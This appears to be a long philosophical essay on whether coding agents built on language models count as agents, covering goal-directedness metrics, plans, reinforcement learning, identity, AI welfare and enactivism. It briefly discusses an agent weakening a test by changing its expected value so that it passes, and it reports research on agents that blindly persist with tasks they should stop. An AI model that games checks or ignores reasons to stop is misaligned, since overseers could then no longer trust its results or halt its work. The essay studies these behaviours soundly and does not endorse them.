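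The first step is to say what someone pursuing the goal would do. Assuming perfect choices would be too strict, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that still achieves it, so as not to build in any further assumptions. For a single decision, this gives option d the probability

p(d) = exp(β·u(d)) / Σ exp(β·u(d′))

where u(d) is how well the option serves the goal on average, the sum runs over all the options, and β stands for competence. When β is zero the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes nearly certain. The second step is to choose the β that best predicts what the system really did, and compare the result with a random guess among the n options:

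MEG = max over β of E[ log p(d) − log(1/n) ]

E means the average over the system's actual choices, and the logarithms are natural ones. Over a series of decisions, the terms add up.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best β makes p equal to 0.8 for going towards the cheese and 0.2 for going away. The average log-probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Choosing by coin toss gives log 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's MEG. A mouse that wanders at random gets 0. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the result was an accident, whether the result is good or bad.

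Reaching an easy goal is little evidence that an agent was pursuing it. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid where the agent had to reach a target without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the target from one square to four, the agent's measured goal-directedness towards it fell, although its behaviour was optimal each time. Similarly, if almost any edit would pass a test, a coding agent that passes it has given little sign that it was trying to.

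The score also depends on the proposed goal, which matters a great deal for a system that takes instructions. Suppose developers ask a coding agent to make a test pass in half of its sessions and fail in the other half, for instance to check that the test can catch a known fault. The agent has two possible edits, one for each result, and always does as asked. It scores 0 for the goal "the test passes", because it brings about a pass only half the time, but 0.69 for the goal "the test does what the developer asked". MacDermott and colleagues make the general point that the full goal-directedness of such agents is visible only if the description of the goal includes the instruction.

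MEG is less useful for separating means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it will look at least as strongly directed at the intermediate outcome as at the distant one. If the agent can please the developer only through the test result, its behaviour will fit "wants the test to pass" at least as well as "wants to please the developer". To see a difference, one would have to cut the link between the two, as Kenton and colleagues do. MEG can also give trivial answers, because nearly any fixed behaviour is perfectly directed at producing itself. Measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it writes would therefore mean little.

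### Do language models use the abilities they have?

A low score can mean that an agent isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities towards a given goal, and compute it as

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

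Suppose random choices would build a tower 15 centimetres high on average, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17. If the model averages 16, its score is 0.5. A weak model that does the best it can scores 1, so it can outscore a stronger model that doesn't.

To estimate what a model could do, the researchers first tested it on the parts of a task separately. The tasks used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block repeatedly, but each measurement had a typical error of about 10%, so a careful builder would average several. The researchers recorded how accurately each model estimated a height when that was its only task, then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy. Other tasks required the model to divide the blocks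 into two towers of nearly equal height, or to build towers while a fifth of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupted it.

The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1. Every model measured less when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a poor pair of towers. The longer text of the larger tasks did not explain the drop. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each one. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it performed well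 below its ability.

Those models are now old, and recent complaints about AI agents often concern too much determination. *Just Do It!?* (2025) measures "blind goal-directedness", which means continuing a task despite reasons to stop or reconsider, in agents that operate ordinary computer programs. A second language model reviews each agent's reasoning and actions, judging separately whether the agent set out to do something undesirable and whether it finished. An agent could do well by Everitt and colleagues' measure and badly by this one, because it could use all its abilities to pursue a goal when it shouldn't.

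A newer experiment shows how a goal from the prompt can compete with something left over from training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, could find its way through grids to a goal square. Its moves got worse as the grids became larger and more cluttered, but rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. One would expect this of a system guided by the task and not by the look of a particular grid. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time.

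The researchers then removed the door and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of its runs, and 75% of the moves that took it off the best route went towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned from text about games that keys mean progress. The prompt gave it one goal, but it also showed a weak tendency towards another that nobody had asked for. Many of its wrong moves would have been right on the inaccurate map that the researchers decoded from inside the model, so judging it by behaviour alone would have underestimated how goal-directed it was.

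### Does the answer depend on who is looking?

All these tests require someone to decide in advance what the system is and what its goal might be. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that this is unavoidable. They start from a common account of agency, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that each property depends on a choice that the system itself does not determine, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

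With a coding agent, all four are easy to see:

- **Boundary.** One could draw it around the model, around the model and its harness, or around both and the memory file. *Tools, Agents, and Sycophantic Things*, an online essay, raises the same problem for Dennett, since the intentional stance might apply to a single chat, to one running copy of a model, or to the model in general.
- **Source of action.** In a causal diagram that includes the developer's request, the repair may appear to start with the developer. Without the request, it starts with the agent.
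- **Goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal. One can say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees aims at 20 degrees. A goal of complete indifference fits every possible behaviour, because nothing the system does would count against it.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change in the rule counts. This is the question about frozen weights again.

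Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, develop the third point. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and goals can be divided this way without limit. They conclude that existing measures show how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of it. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, go further and argue that agency is something people attribute to one another in social life. They warn that a company may find it convenient to attribute agency to a product when the product does harm.

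The choice of frame isn't arbitrary merely because it is a choice, although Abel and colleagues call it arbitrary. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the seat and moving fast relative to the platform, but once the frame is fixed, there is a fact about the passenger's speed. Likewise, if the frame is the model and harness together, over one session, with the test result as the candidate goal, there is a fact about whether the agent changes its edits when the test changes. Timaite and Castelle may be right about how people assign blame, but the result of changing the test doesn't depend on what anyone calls the agent.

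The comparison with motion is imperfect, because physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency, and they acknowledge that they have not yet defined frames mathematically. Following Dennett, they suggest choosing frames that predict or explain more. This excludes the rock that "wants" to roll downhill, since gravity already predicts its motion.

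It also helps to draw the same boundary around both systems when comparing them. While running, the coding agent adapts to a changed test, but the thermostat does not adapt to a changed heater. If the people and processes that made them are included, both adapt. The running thermostat looks equal to the coding agent only if one counts its designers' adjustments as its own and ignores how the agent adapts using its context window.

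### Why behaviour does not show who set the goal

Behavioural tests can show that an agent pursues an outcome, how closely its choices fit that outcome, and which changes it can cope with. They give the same kind of result for the unassigned agent, which went looking for misdated orders without being given a task. It was searching the shop's exported file for an order that would refute its guess about swapped days and months. Suppose the agent learns from the manual that its search tool skips half the lines of any long file, and then writes its own script to read every line. It has changed its policy because its actions no longer led to an answer. The answer was its goal in the same sense that the passing test was the assigned agent's goal. The tests compare behaviour with a candidate goal, regardless of where that goal came from.

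Kenton and colleagues' procedure can fail to identify whose goal it is. In one of their examples, a robot helps a person get what the person wants, so the two share a measure of success. The procedure then assigns both the person's and the robot's decisions to one agent. A developer and a coding agent working to make the same test pass are in much the same position.

Varying the developer's request would show whether the agent's goal changes with it, but not whose goal it is. An employee who changes tasks when asked may do so out of their own commitment to the job. An agent that kept its goal whatever anyone typed would not necessarily have chosen it, since the goal might have come from rewards that a company picked during training.

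## What must an agent have inside it?

A system with a stored response for every possible situation could pass the behavioural tests for agency without working anything out. Many philosophers therefore think that something inside an agent must produce its behaviour in the right way. They disagree about whether this requires beliefs and desires, plans, a history of learning, or a stable identity to which all of these belong.

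### Acting for a reason

The usual starting point is the standard theory of action, which grew out of work by Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe held that people act intentionally when a "Why?" question about their reasons applies to what they do. In her example, a man works a pump that sends poisoned water to a house. Asked why he is moving his arm, he can answer that he is pumping. Asked why he is pumping, he can answer that he means to poison the people inside. If the pump also clicks out a rhythm that he says he hadn't noticed, he is making the rhythm unintentionally.

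Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a reason must also cause the action, which Anscombe did not accept. He took a reason to be a desire combined with a belief that the action would serve it. A woman might want fresh air, believe that opening the window would let some in, and yet open it only to hear what the neighbours are saying. She had two reasons to open the window but acted only on the second, which Davidson explains by saying that only the second caused her action.

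The assigned agent, which a developer told to fix a failing date test, seems to have something like both parts. It is trying to get the test to pass, and it has written down a guess that the date function tries the month-first format too early. If someone asks why it then ran the function on 25 April, it will say that it was checking the guess. But a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any command, so the answer alone is weak evidence. Davidson's condition suggests a better test, which is to pause the agent after it writes the guess, replace the guess with "the server's time zone is shifting the date", and let it continue. The written guess was guiding the agent if it now checks the time zone, but not if it still tries 25 April.

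Davidson later pointed out that it isn't enough for a desire and a belief to cause the action either. A climber might want to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, know that loosening his grip would do it, and be so unnerved by the thought that he loosens it by accident. His desire and belief cause the fall, but he doesn't drop the man on purpose. Something similar could happen in a language model if a guess about dates made it more likely to write "25/04/2026" only because dates tend to follow dates in text.

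O'Brien (2019), in *Intentional agency*, asks what else separates an intentional agent from a simpler creature. She imagines a bee that keeps flying at nectar behind a barrier, however much evidence it has that it can't get through. An intentional agent would revise its information and could hold back hopeless desires. It would also have some independence from the desires that biology or a designer gave it. Chance doesn't provide this independence. O'Brien describes a computer that suppresses a designer's goal 80% of the time and acts on it otherwise, and she doubts that the computer itself controls anything. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same doubt applies to a coding agent that abandons one task in five for no reason.

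O'Brien also compares a cat with a child. The cat stops stalking a pigeon because a dog frightens her. The child leaves an apple alone because it belongs to her friend and she thinks it would be wrong to take it. Only the child treats a fact as a reason. When the assigned agent leaves the expected date in the test unchanged, it may be like the child and have worked out that changing the date would defeat the developer's purpose. Or it might be more like the cat, if training has made such edits unlikely. O'Brien is inclined to count both the cat and the child as intentional agents, so the second explanation would not by itself show that the coding agent isn't one.

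### Can a plan file be an intention?

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that belief and desire leave out commitment. Someone may want to visit both Paris and Rome in July and decide on Paris. She then stops comparing the two cities, starts planning trains and hotels, and rules out a dinner in Rome on the same dates. She can still change her mind, but she needs a reason, such as the trains no longer running. Bratman thought people need such intentions because they have little time to deliberate and because others rely on what they will do.

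A coding agent has a similar need, since it could reconsider the whole job after every command. Suppose it writes a plan file that says to put the day-first format before the others, leave the tests alone and run the full suite at the end. Later, after compaction has removed most of the conversation, it notices that changing the expected date would also make the test pass. If it rules that out because of the plan and then works out how to do the next item, the file is helping to fill the role Bratman gives to intentions. The agent would not be committed to the plan if it weighed it as just one suggestion among several.

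The commitment therefore depends on how the model uses the file. A model that obeyed any file called "plan", including one left over from another job, would be too rigid, because intentions, as Bratman describes them, can be revised for good reasons. Agents that carry on when they ought to stop, as some did in *Just Do It!?*, persist as if they had an intention but aren't ready to reconsider it.

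*Plans, Planning, and Intention*, an anonymous 2026 conference abstract, challenges Bratman's view that people form an intention to pursue an end and then work out the means. It defines planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment. In experiments where a first choice affects which options come next, people's first choices reflect the value of those later options and the chance of reaching them. They seem to have compared means before settling on an end. This is good evidence about how people reach decisions, but weaker evidence about whether a decision, once made, should stand. An agent with unlimited time might not need intentions, since it could rerun every simulation at each step. A coding agent benefits from a settled plan because each query uses resources and it forgets much of what it worked out earlier.

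### Does reinforcement learning make an agent?

Bratman and Davidson are concerned with what happens in an agent around the time it acts, while the philosopher Patrick Butlin considers how the system learned to act as it does. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts from a theory of Fred Dretske's. When a bird learns to peck at red pellets, an internal state that correlates with red pellets comes to cause pecking because of that correlation. Dretske thought this was enough for the pecking to be an action.

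Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program from 2012 that labels pictures, passes the same test. It learned to answer "panda" because a pattern inside it correlated with pictures of pandas. But its answers didn't affect which picture came next, so it could not learn to do one thing for the sake of another. Butlin therefore adds the requirement that the learning be sensitive to instrumental value, the value an action has because of what it leads to.

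Reinforcement learning has this sensitivity. Suppose an agent must read a function before it can edit it correctly, and only the correct edit earns a reward, of 1. In Q-learning, a common method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action it corrects the estimate by a fraction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the next state, and γ discounts later rewards. Let γ be 0.9, let the fraction be one half, and start every estimate at 0. On the first attempt, reading earns nothing and leads to an edit that the agent still values at 0, so the value of reading stays at 0. The edit earns 1, and its value rises to 0.5. On the second attempt, reading again earns nothing, but it now leads to something worth 0.5. The correction term is 0 + 0.9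 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the value of reading rises to 0.225. The agent comes to read the function because of what reading makes possible.

Developers who train language models on coding tasks often reward a whole run rather than each step. This training would still meet Butlin's condition for agency, because he accepts methods that credit an action with all the reward that came after it. A model trained only to predict the next word of existing text doesn't meet the condition, because its outputs during training didn't affect what it received next.

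A coding agent's weights stay fixed while it works. Butlin argues that an output is an action because of the process that shaped it, so a system that can no longer learn is still an agent, much as a pianist who can no longer learn new pieces can still play the old ones. On this view, the assigned agent and the unassigned agent, which looked for misdated orders without a task, have the same status because they have the same weights and the same past. Kenton and colleagues instead looked for adaptation to changed circumstances, which a frozen game-playing policy generally lacks.

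The view has the less comfortable consequence that two models could write the same reasoning and make the same repair, and only one of them would be acting. Suppose a company records thousands of repairs by a model trained with reinforcement learning, then trains a second model to imitate the records. Butlin says that such a mimic is not an agent, because its own learning never depended on what its outputs led to.

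Someone might reply that the mimic is an agent because it reasons about consequences as it works. Butlin argues that theories based on reasoning in the moment can't explain the difference between AlexNet and DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the score. Neither does much reasoning, yet only DQN acts for the sake of later rewards. This shows that a system can be an agent without such reasoning, but it doesn't settle whether such reasoning could be enough. Butlin also allows that a chatbot could take instrumental actions if it could predict where a conversation would go and evaluate the possibilities. A mimic that does this with commands and test results seems to have a good claim to be an agent, however it was trained.

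### Dung's five dimensions

The philosopher Leonard Dung doubts that one condition can do all the work. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes each system by a profile with five dimensions, so that one system can be more of an agent in some respects and less in others. Applied to the two coding examples, the profile looks roughly like this:

| Dimension | At a low level | At a high level | Assigned agent | Unassigned agent |
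|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Ascribing a goal helps predict what it does | It chooses actions by the value of their likely outcomes | Probably high | Probably high |
| Autonomy | It starts acting without a prompt | It also learns, and develops goals its designer didn't give it | Needs a prompt, and has a goal from the developer | Needs a prompt, but forms a new question |
| Efficacy (direct impact) | It affects a virtual environment, or a person supervises it | It acts on the physical world unaided | Low: repairs code | Low: writes a script and a note |
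| Planning | It has learned to take steps for what they lead to | It keeps to coherent plans over long periods | Low: one short repair | Low: one short inquiry |
| Intentionality (acting for reasons) | It has beliefs that evidence can change | It reflects on its reasons and endorses or rejects them | Belief-like states, but no reflection in the example | The same |

Psychologists test rats for the higher kind of goal-directedness by training them to press a lever for food and then making the food unpleasant. A rat that acts from habit keeps pressing for a while, but a rat that is thinking of the food immediately presses less. A coding agent that stops working on a test as soon as it learns that the test no longer matters behaves like the second rat.

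The scores for autonomy are the least secure. Dung denies even minimal autonomy to a chatbot that waits for a prompt, but grants it to a video game character that keeps moving by itself. If an engineer set a timer to send the coding agent an opening message every morning, the agent might count as starting itself by Dung's criterion, even though its model and goals would be the same. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, put more weight on who sets the goal. They observe that people still specify most AI agents' goals and leave the agents to choose subgoals and plans, but they don't think the idea of agency requires this.

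The table's scores also describe two episodes, whereas Dung's profile describes what a system can do. Both episodes used the same model and harness, so if the unassigned agent can form a new question, the assigned agent could have too, but it had no occasion to. Strictly, the two agents share one profile and differ in what they were doing.

Dung and Butlin disagree about what it takes to act for reasons. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that a system acts for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to search ahead and choose. Dung replies that this is only the higher kind of goal-directedness, and that acting for reasons requires beliefs the system can reflect on and then endorse or reject. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) is closer to Butlin's view, since on its account agency requires the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently.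 The assigned agent showed some of this ability when it worked out what would happen with an untested date if its guess were right. Nothing in the example required it to take the further step of reflecting on whether the repair was worth making.

### Coherence between goals

An agent could have beliefs, plans and the right history and still achieve nothing because its actions kept cancelling one another out. Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that accounts of agency based on inner states usually don't address this problem. Dennett's view already requires coherence, because a system that kept undoing its own work would show no pattern for goals to explain. Accounts based on real representations inside a system don't guarantee coherence, because a system could represent each of its goals perfectly well even if the goals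 conflicted. Shea concludes that these accounts need to add coherence as a separate dimension.

In *Representation and Agency*, a summary of the paper, Shea gives the example of a guest at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep his friends' respect. He needs to weigh the two fairly consistently. If he holds back at one moment and gorges himself at the next, he may end up with neither. The danger grows as a system gets better at pursuing goals, since it has more ways to undermine itself. Shea grants that people are often incoherent, so the requirement for coherence is a matter of degree.

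Suppose a developer asks a coding agent working on an online shop to keep every test passing and remove unused code. The agent deletes an old function, sees a test fail and puts the function back. Two hours later it notices that no page of the shop uses the function and deletes it again. Each step is sensible by itself. The agent could avoid the cycle with a record of the first deletion in its context window, a note that a test needs the function, or the habit of running the full test suite after every change. Much of this lies outside the model, in the harness and the repository, and compaction can remove some of it.

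The developer's request also helps the assigned agent stay on task, because it normally remains in the prompt. The unassigned agent's question is one more line in a growing history, so a stray error message could more easily divert the agent. It needs better coherence mechanisms to finish what it started. These would make its purposes steadier, but they wouldn't settle whether the purposes are its own.

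### Is it the same agent from one moment to the next?

Unless a coding agent has an identity, it is unclear whose plan is steady and whose beliefs are changing. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents don't have a stable one. They say that any agent must meet four conditions:

- an observer can tell it apart from its surroundings and from other agents;
- it remains the same agent during a session;
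- it remains recognisable from one session to the next;
- its statements, aims and actions don't contradict one another.

Perrier and Bennett say agents fail to meet these conditions because of four features of the underlying models. The model keeps no record between queries. It chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce different results. Small changes in wording can greatly change its answers. Everything reaches it as text, which may leave out or distort what is happening.

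Perrier and Bennett argue that memory doesn't solve this, because a memory file is only more text in the prompt, and the model can contradict it. If two agents shared a memory store, or one agent switched between several, it might also be unclear how many agents there were. Plans and written reasoning don't help much either, since the same unreliable model produces them. Perrier and Bennett accept that people change too, but say that a person persists however anyone describes them, whereas a new description in the prompt can alter a language-model agent.

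How serious this is depends on the task. To say that one agent made a guess and then tested it, we only need the two neighbouring steps to be connected, and the history that the harness resends connects them. Two runs might use different commands and still put the day-first format first, but we would expect at least that much variation from a programmer on two different mornings. A promise to leave a function alone until June requires much more, because something bound by that promise has to exist in June.

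Perrier and Bennett concede that a corporation, which has no body, gets its identity from stable legal practices. This helps the other side, because a harness could supply something similar. In Anthropic's hosted service, where the log of events outlasts any one harness, rules about which sessions may add to a log could be used to tell agents apart. The identity would then belong to the whole arrangement rather than to the model, and the company running it could change the rules.

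A record also has to influence what the agent does. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, require an agent's actions and goals to depend on its accessible history, which is what it has learned and done as an individual. They judged that language models were not yet agents, but thought that systems that store and use their own experiences might become agents. Butlin is concerned with the model's training, which every copy shares, whereas van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's condition is about what happened to this agent in this repository. A memory file can hold some of that history.

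Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, propose a way to test whether stored memories amount to a continuing self. They look for memories, a self-description and goals that the system treats as its own, and they count each of these only if changing it changes later decisions. In one proposed test, experimenters change only who made a commitment. One version of a coding agent's memory file might read "I promised to leave this function alone until June", and the other "another agent promised to leave this function alone until June". An agent that only pursues goals should act the same in both cases. If the agent has a self in Yoshizawa and Kanai's sense, it should keep the promise more often when it made the promise itself, even at some disadvantage and without being told to. They expect many current agents with memory to pass basic versions of their tests.

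A pass would answer part of the objection by showing that stored text can hold an agent to its past, but it would not show how many agents there are. Yoshizawa and Kanai define a self by its present contents and what those contents do, so an engineer who copies the memory file and starts a second agent has produced the same self twice, at least until the two have different experiences. If both copies remember the June promise, and one keeps it while the other breaks it, their account implies that the promiser both kept and broke its word. To settle whether the promise was kept, the shop would need a rule about which copy counts as the original's successor, much as company law determines which firm inherits a debt after a split.

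### Robust agency and moral status

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) arrange several of these ideas into levels. They define "robust agency" as pursuing goals through particular kinds of mental states and processes, a narrower sense than the one in which a thermostat is an agent. An intentional agent has beliefs, desires and intentions that together produce its behaviour. A reflective agent can also examine its own attitudes and accept or reject them. A rational agent can also ask whether its attitudes and actions are justified, and adopt principles of conduct.

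The assigned agent may be an intentional agent, if states that play the role of beliefs and desires are enough. To show reflective agency, it might notice that it was inclined to change the expected date and reject the inclination. To show rational agency, it might decide that nobody should make a test pass by weakening it, and apply that principle to tests it had never seen. A language model can easily write that it has done these things, so, as with Davidson's reasons, the evidence would have to come from what those statements changed. In 2024, Long and colleagues claimed that language agents already had some of the key properties of robust agency, such as flexible planning, memory and a degree of reflection on their own reasoning, but did not claim that they were robustly agentic.

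In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, Long and colleagues link robust agency to moral status because, on some theories of welfare, an agent's life goes better when its desires are satisfied and worse when they are frustrated, whether or not it feels the difference. Some philosophers explain harm to the dead this way. Reflection adds desires that an agent has endorsed as its own, and rationality adds the ability to make agreements with others, which some ethical theories treat as a ground for respect. Long and colleagues conclude only that there is a realistic possibility that robust agency is enough for an AI system to matter morally, and they admit that this is more controversial than the case based on consciousness. *Response to Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, an online essay, asks what the harm would be if a system experiences nothing when its goals fail. Veit (2026), in *Is consciousness required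 for AI welfare?*, argues that nothing can be good or bad for a being that isn't sentient, or capable of experiences that feel good or bad. Even Butlin, who co-led *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, writes in the slides for *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* that sentience "may be necessary" for moral status. Yoshizawa and Kanai reply that people can take precautions without settling the dispute, and that these could be proportionate to the evidence and need not prevent anyone from shutting a system down.

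## Must an agent be something that keeps itself going?

Enactivists doubt that a system that loses nothing by failing is really an agent, even if it has beliefs, plans and a record of its promises. They hold that minds arise from the activity by which a living or self-maintaining system keeps itself going. On this view, a system has goals of its own only if its continued existence depends, at least indirectly, on how well it does. This would explain why sugar matters to a bacterium but room temperature doesn't matter to a thermostat. It may also mean that no coding agent now in use has goals of its own.

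### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) looked for what definitions of agency from several fields have in common. They concluded that an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They turned this into three conditions, which they consider jointly necessary and sufficient for agency.

**Individuality** means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A gas in a jar doesn't qualify, because only the jar holds it together. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. The philosopher Hans Jonas argued that artefacts get their identity from the people who recognise them. If agents did too, those people would need someone else to recognise them, and so on without end. Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that an agent must define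 itself.

**Interactional asymmetry** means that the system is the active source of its dealings with the environment. A cell isn't acting when water seeps into it, and a kitten isn't acting when its mother pulls it close to keep it warm. But it is hard to say what makes something a source. It can't be supplying the energy, because a gliding bird uses the wind's. Statistics may not help either, since a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it move in much the same way for most of the descent. Barandiaran and colleagues' answer is that an agent changes the conditions under which it and the environment affect each other:

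dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)

Δp = H(S)

S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment. In the first two lines, each changes at a rate that depends on both, under a set of conditions Q. In the last line, the agent's state alters p, which is some part of Q, for a limited time. For example, by jumping off a rock, a diver replaces the conditions of standing with those of free fall, and gravity then pulls the diver down. The environment typically doesn't alter the conditions in a comparable way. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses which quantities to treat as conditions and which as ordinary variables.

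**Normativity** means that the system can succeed or fail by a standard of its own. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they aren't actions because they don't serve any of the person's goals. A planet has no standard, since it can't fail to obey the law of gravity. A designer's standard isn't enough, and Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system that only optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency. But they allow norms to start outside the individual, as social norms do, provided the individual adopts them and is affected by success or failure.

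### Why a cell can pass

Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, shows how a very simple system could meet these conditions. The example is a protocell, a hypothetical forerunner of living cells, with three reactions:

A → B + W

B → C + M

C + F → 2A

F is food, W is waste, and M is a molecule that joins with others like it to form a membrane. One round starts with one A and one F, and ends with two A, one W and one M. The reactions make more of their own ingredients and a membrane that keeps them together. Biologists call this autopoiesis, meaning that a system produces the parts that produce it. Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea in the early 1970s to describe what living things have in common.

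The protocell has individuality because it makes its own boundary. It also has norms that no observer chose, because some ways of working keep it going and others don't. If B produces M too slowly, the membrane decays faster than it grows. If the membrane admits food too slowly, the cycle runs down, and if it admits food too fast, the protocell bursts. When the membrane adjusts what it lets through to stay within these limits, the protocell also has asymmetry. A tornado sustains its own pattern for a while too, but it can't adjust to keep itself going when the weather changes.

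Before co-writing *Defining Agency*, Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that autopoiesis alone doesn't make an agent. Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, explain why. A system whose surroundings met all its needs could keep producing itself without ever having to move, as some bacteria do inside the cells of other organisms. It would fall apart in surroundings that provided less. Di Paolo therefore added adaptivity as a requirement. Any living system can tolerate a range of changes, and it is adaptive if it can detect that it is approaching the edge of that range and act before it gets there.

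A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient is the standard example of an agent that keeps itself going. *E. coli* swims in a fairly straight line for a second or so, tumbles, and sets off in a random new direction. It tumbles less often while the sugar concentration is rising, so on average it moves towards more sugar. It does this without a map, sensing only whether the concentration is rising or falling. The sugar fuels the metabolism that rebuilds its membrane and the flagella it swims with.

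Enactivists say that such a system is precarious, because its parts would run down without one another. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) quotes a definition on which the system must constantly "buy time" against the decay of its own parts. Unlike a rock, which persists if nothing happens to it, a bacterium has to keep working to persist. According to enactivists, sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad for it because of this need.

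*E. coli* swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food, because receptors on its surface steer it regardless of how well its metabolism is working. For their example, Barandiaran and colleagues chose a bacterium whose swimming does depend on its metabolism. They leave open how to treat a fixed reflex that happens to be good for the organism.

### What does the assigned agent depend on?

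We have to identify the individual before we can apply the conditions to the agent that a developer told to fix a failing date test. In the full definition, an individual is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest.

The model's weights aren't an individual in this sense. They are stored numbers that would be the same in ten years if nobody touched the disk. The running loop comes closer, because the model and the harness each need the other's output to continue, and if either stops, the other soon stops too.

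The definition also requires the system's adjustments to help maintain the processes that make it up. Nothing the assigned agent does to the date function helps keep the loop running. A failing test gives the model a reason to make another tool call, but a successful repair leads it to send its final message, which ends the loop. A bacterium that finds sugar, by contrast, can go on to look for more.

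We could also count the repository and the memory file as part of the individual. This helps a little, because a note written today can affect what the agent does next week. But the files don't decay without the agent, and someone else has to start next week's session.

Asymmetry is easier to find. The developer's message starts the interaction, but this alone doesn't disqualify the agent, since a gliding bird doesn't start the wind and still counts as an agent. By running the function on 25 April, the agent created a situation in which it would learn something. But Barandiaran and colleagues also say that the whole system must do the regulating. A part that follows a fixed norm, regardless of the state of the rest, acts like an outside constraint on the system. A critic could say this of the frozen weights, although the model's next action also depends on what is in its context window.

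A failed test doesn't threaten anything the agent depends on. The agent comes closest to hunger when its context window fills up and the harness has to compact the history. If the agent itself monitored the remaining space and chose what to discard in order to keep working, it would have a trace of adaptivity.

The unassigned agent, which went looking for misdated orders without being given a task, also fails the enactivist standard. It came up with its own question, but it had nothing to lose if the answer was no, and under that standard choosing a goal isn't enough to make success matter to the agent.

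### The verdict on language models

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. They conclude that language models lack individuality and normativity and only partly meet the asymmetry condition.

Models fail on individuality because people build and maintain them. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard even to say whether the system is the text passing through, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. Models fail on normativity because poor performance doesn't put them at risk and the measure of error used to train them came from outside. As for asymmetry, a model reacts to its prompt much as a ball rolls down a slope, but each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so it can partly shape what it reacts to.

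*Transforming Agency* first appeared in 2024. A later version covers newer systems, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and considers five ways of extending a language model: memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools, and cooperation with other models. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some of his agency by leaving himself notes and photographs. They think these extensions increase a model's asymmetry but don't give it individuality or norms. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, which a journal accepted in January 2026, restates the three conditions unchanged and says in a footnote that robots and other machines need people for their design and continued existence.

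Coding agents now notice many of their own mistakes by running tests, without anyone pointing them out. This makes part of the evidence out of date, because Barandiaran and Almendros had observed that models never notice their mistakes unless someone prompts them to look. An enactivist can reply that the error message is itself a prompt, and that a person wrote the test. This is a reasonable defence, but since agents can now detect failure, it makes the verdict depend on where the standard for failure came from.

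Barandiaran and Almendros call language models "interlocutor automata" rather than dismissing them as parrots. In their view, the models' output has the structure of purposeful activity because they learned from text written by people with purposes, but it isn't guided by any purpose of the models' own. They leave open the possibility that digital systems will develop new forms of agency.

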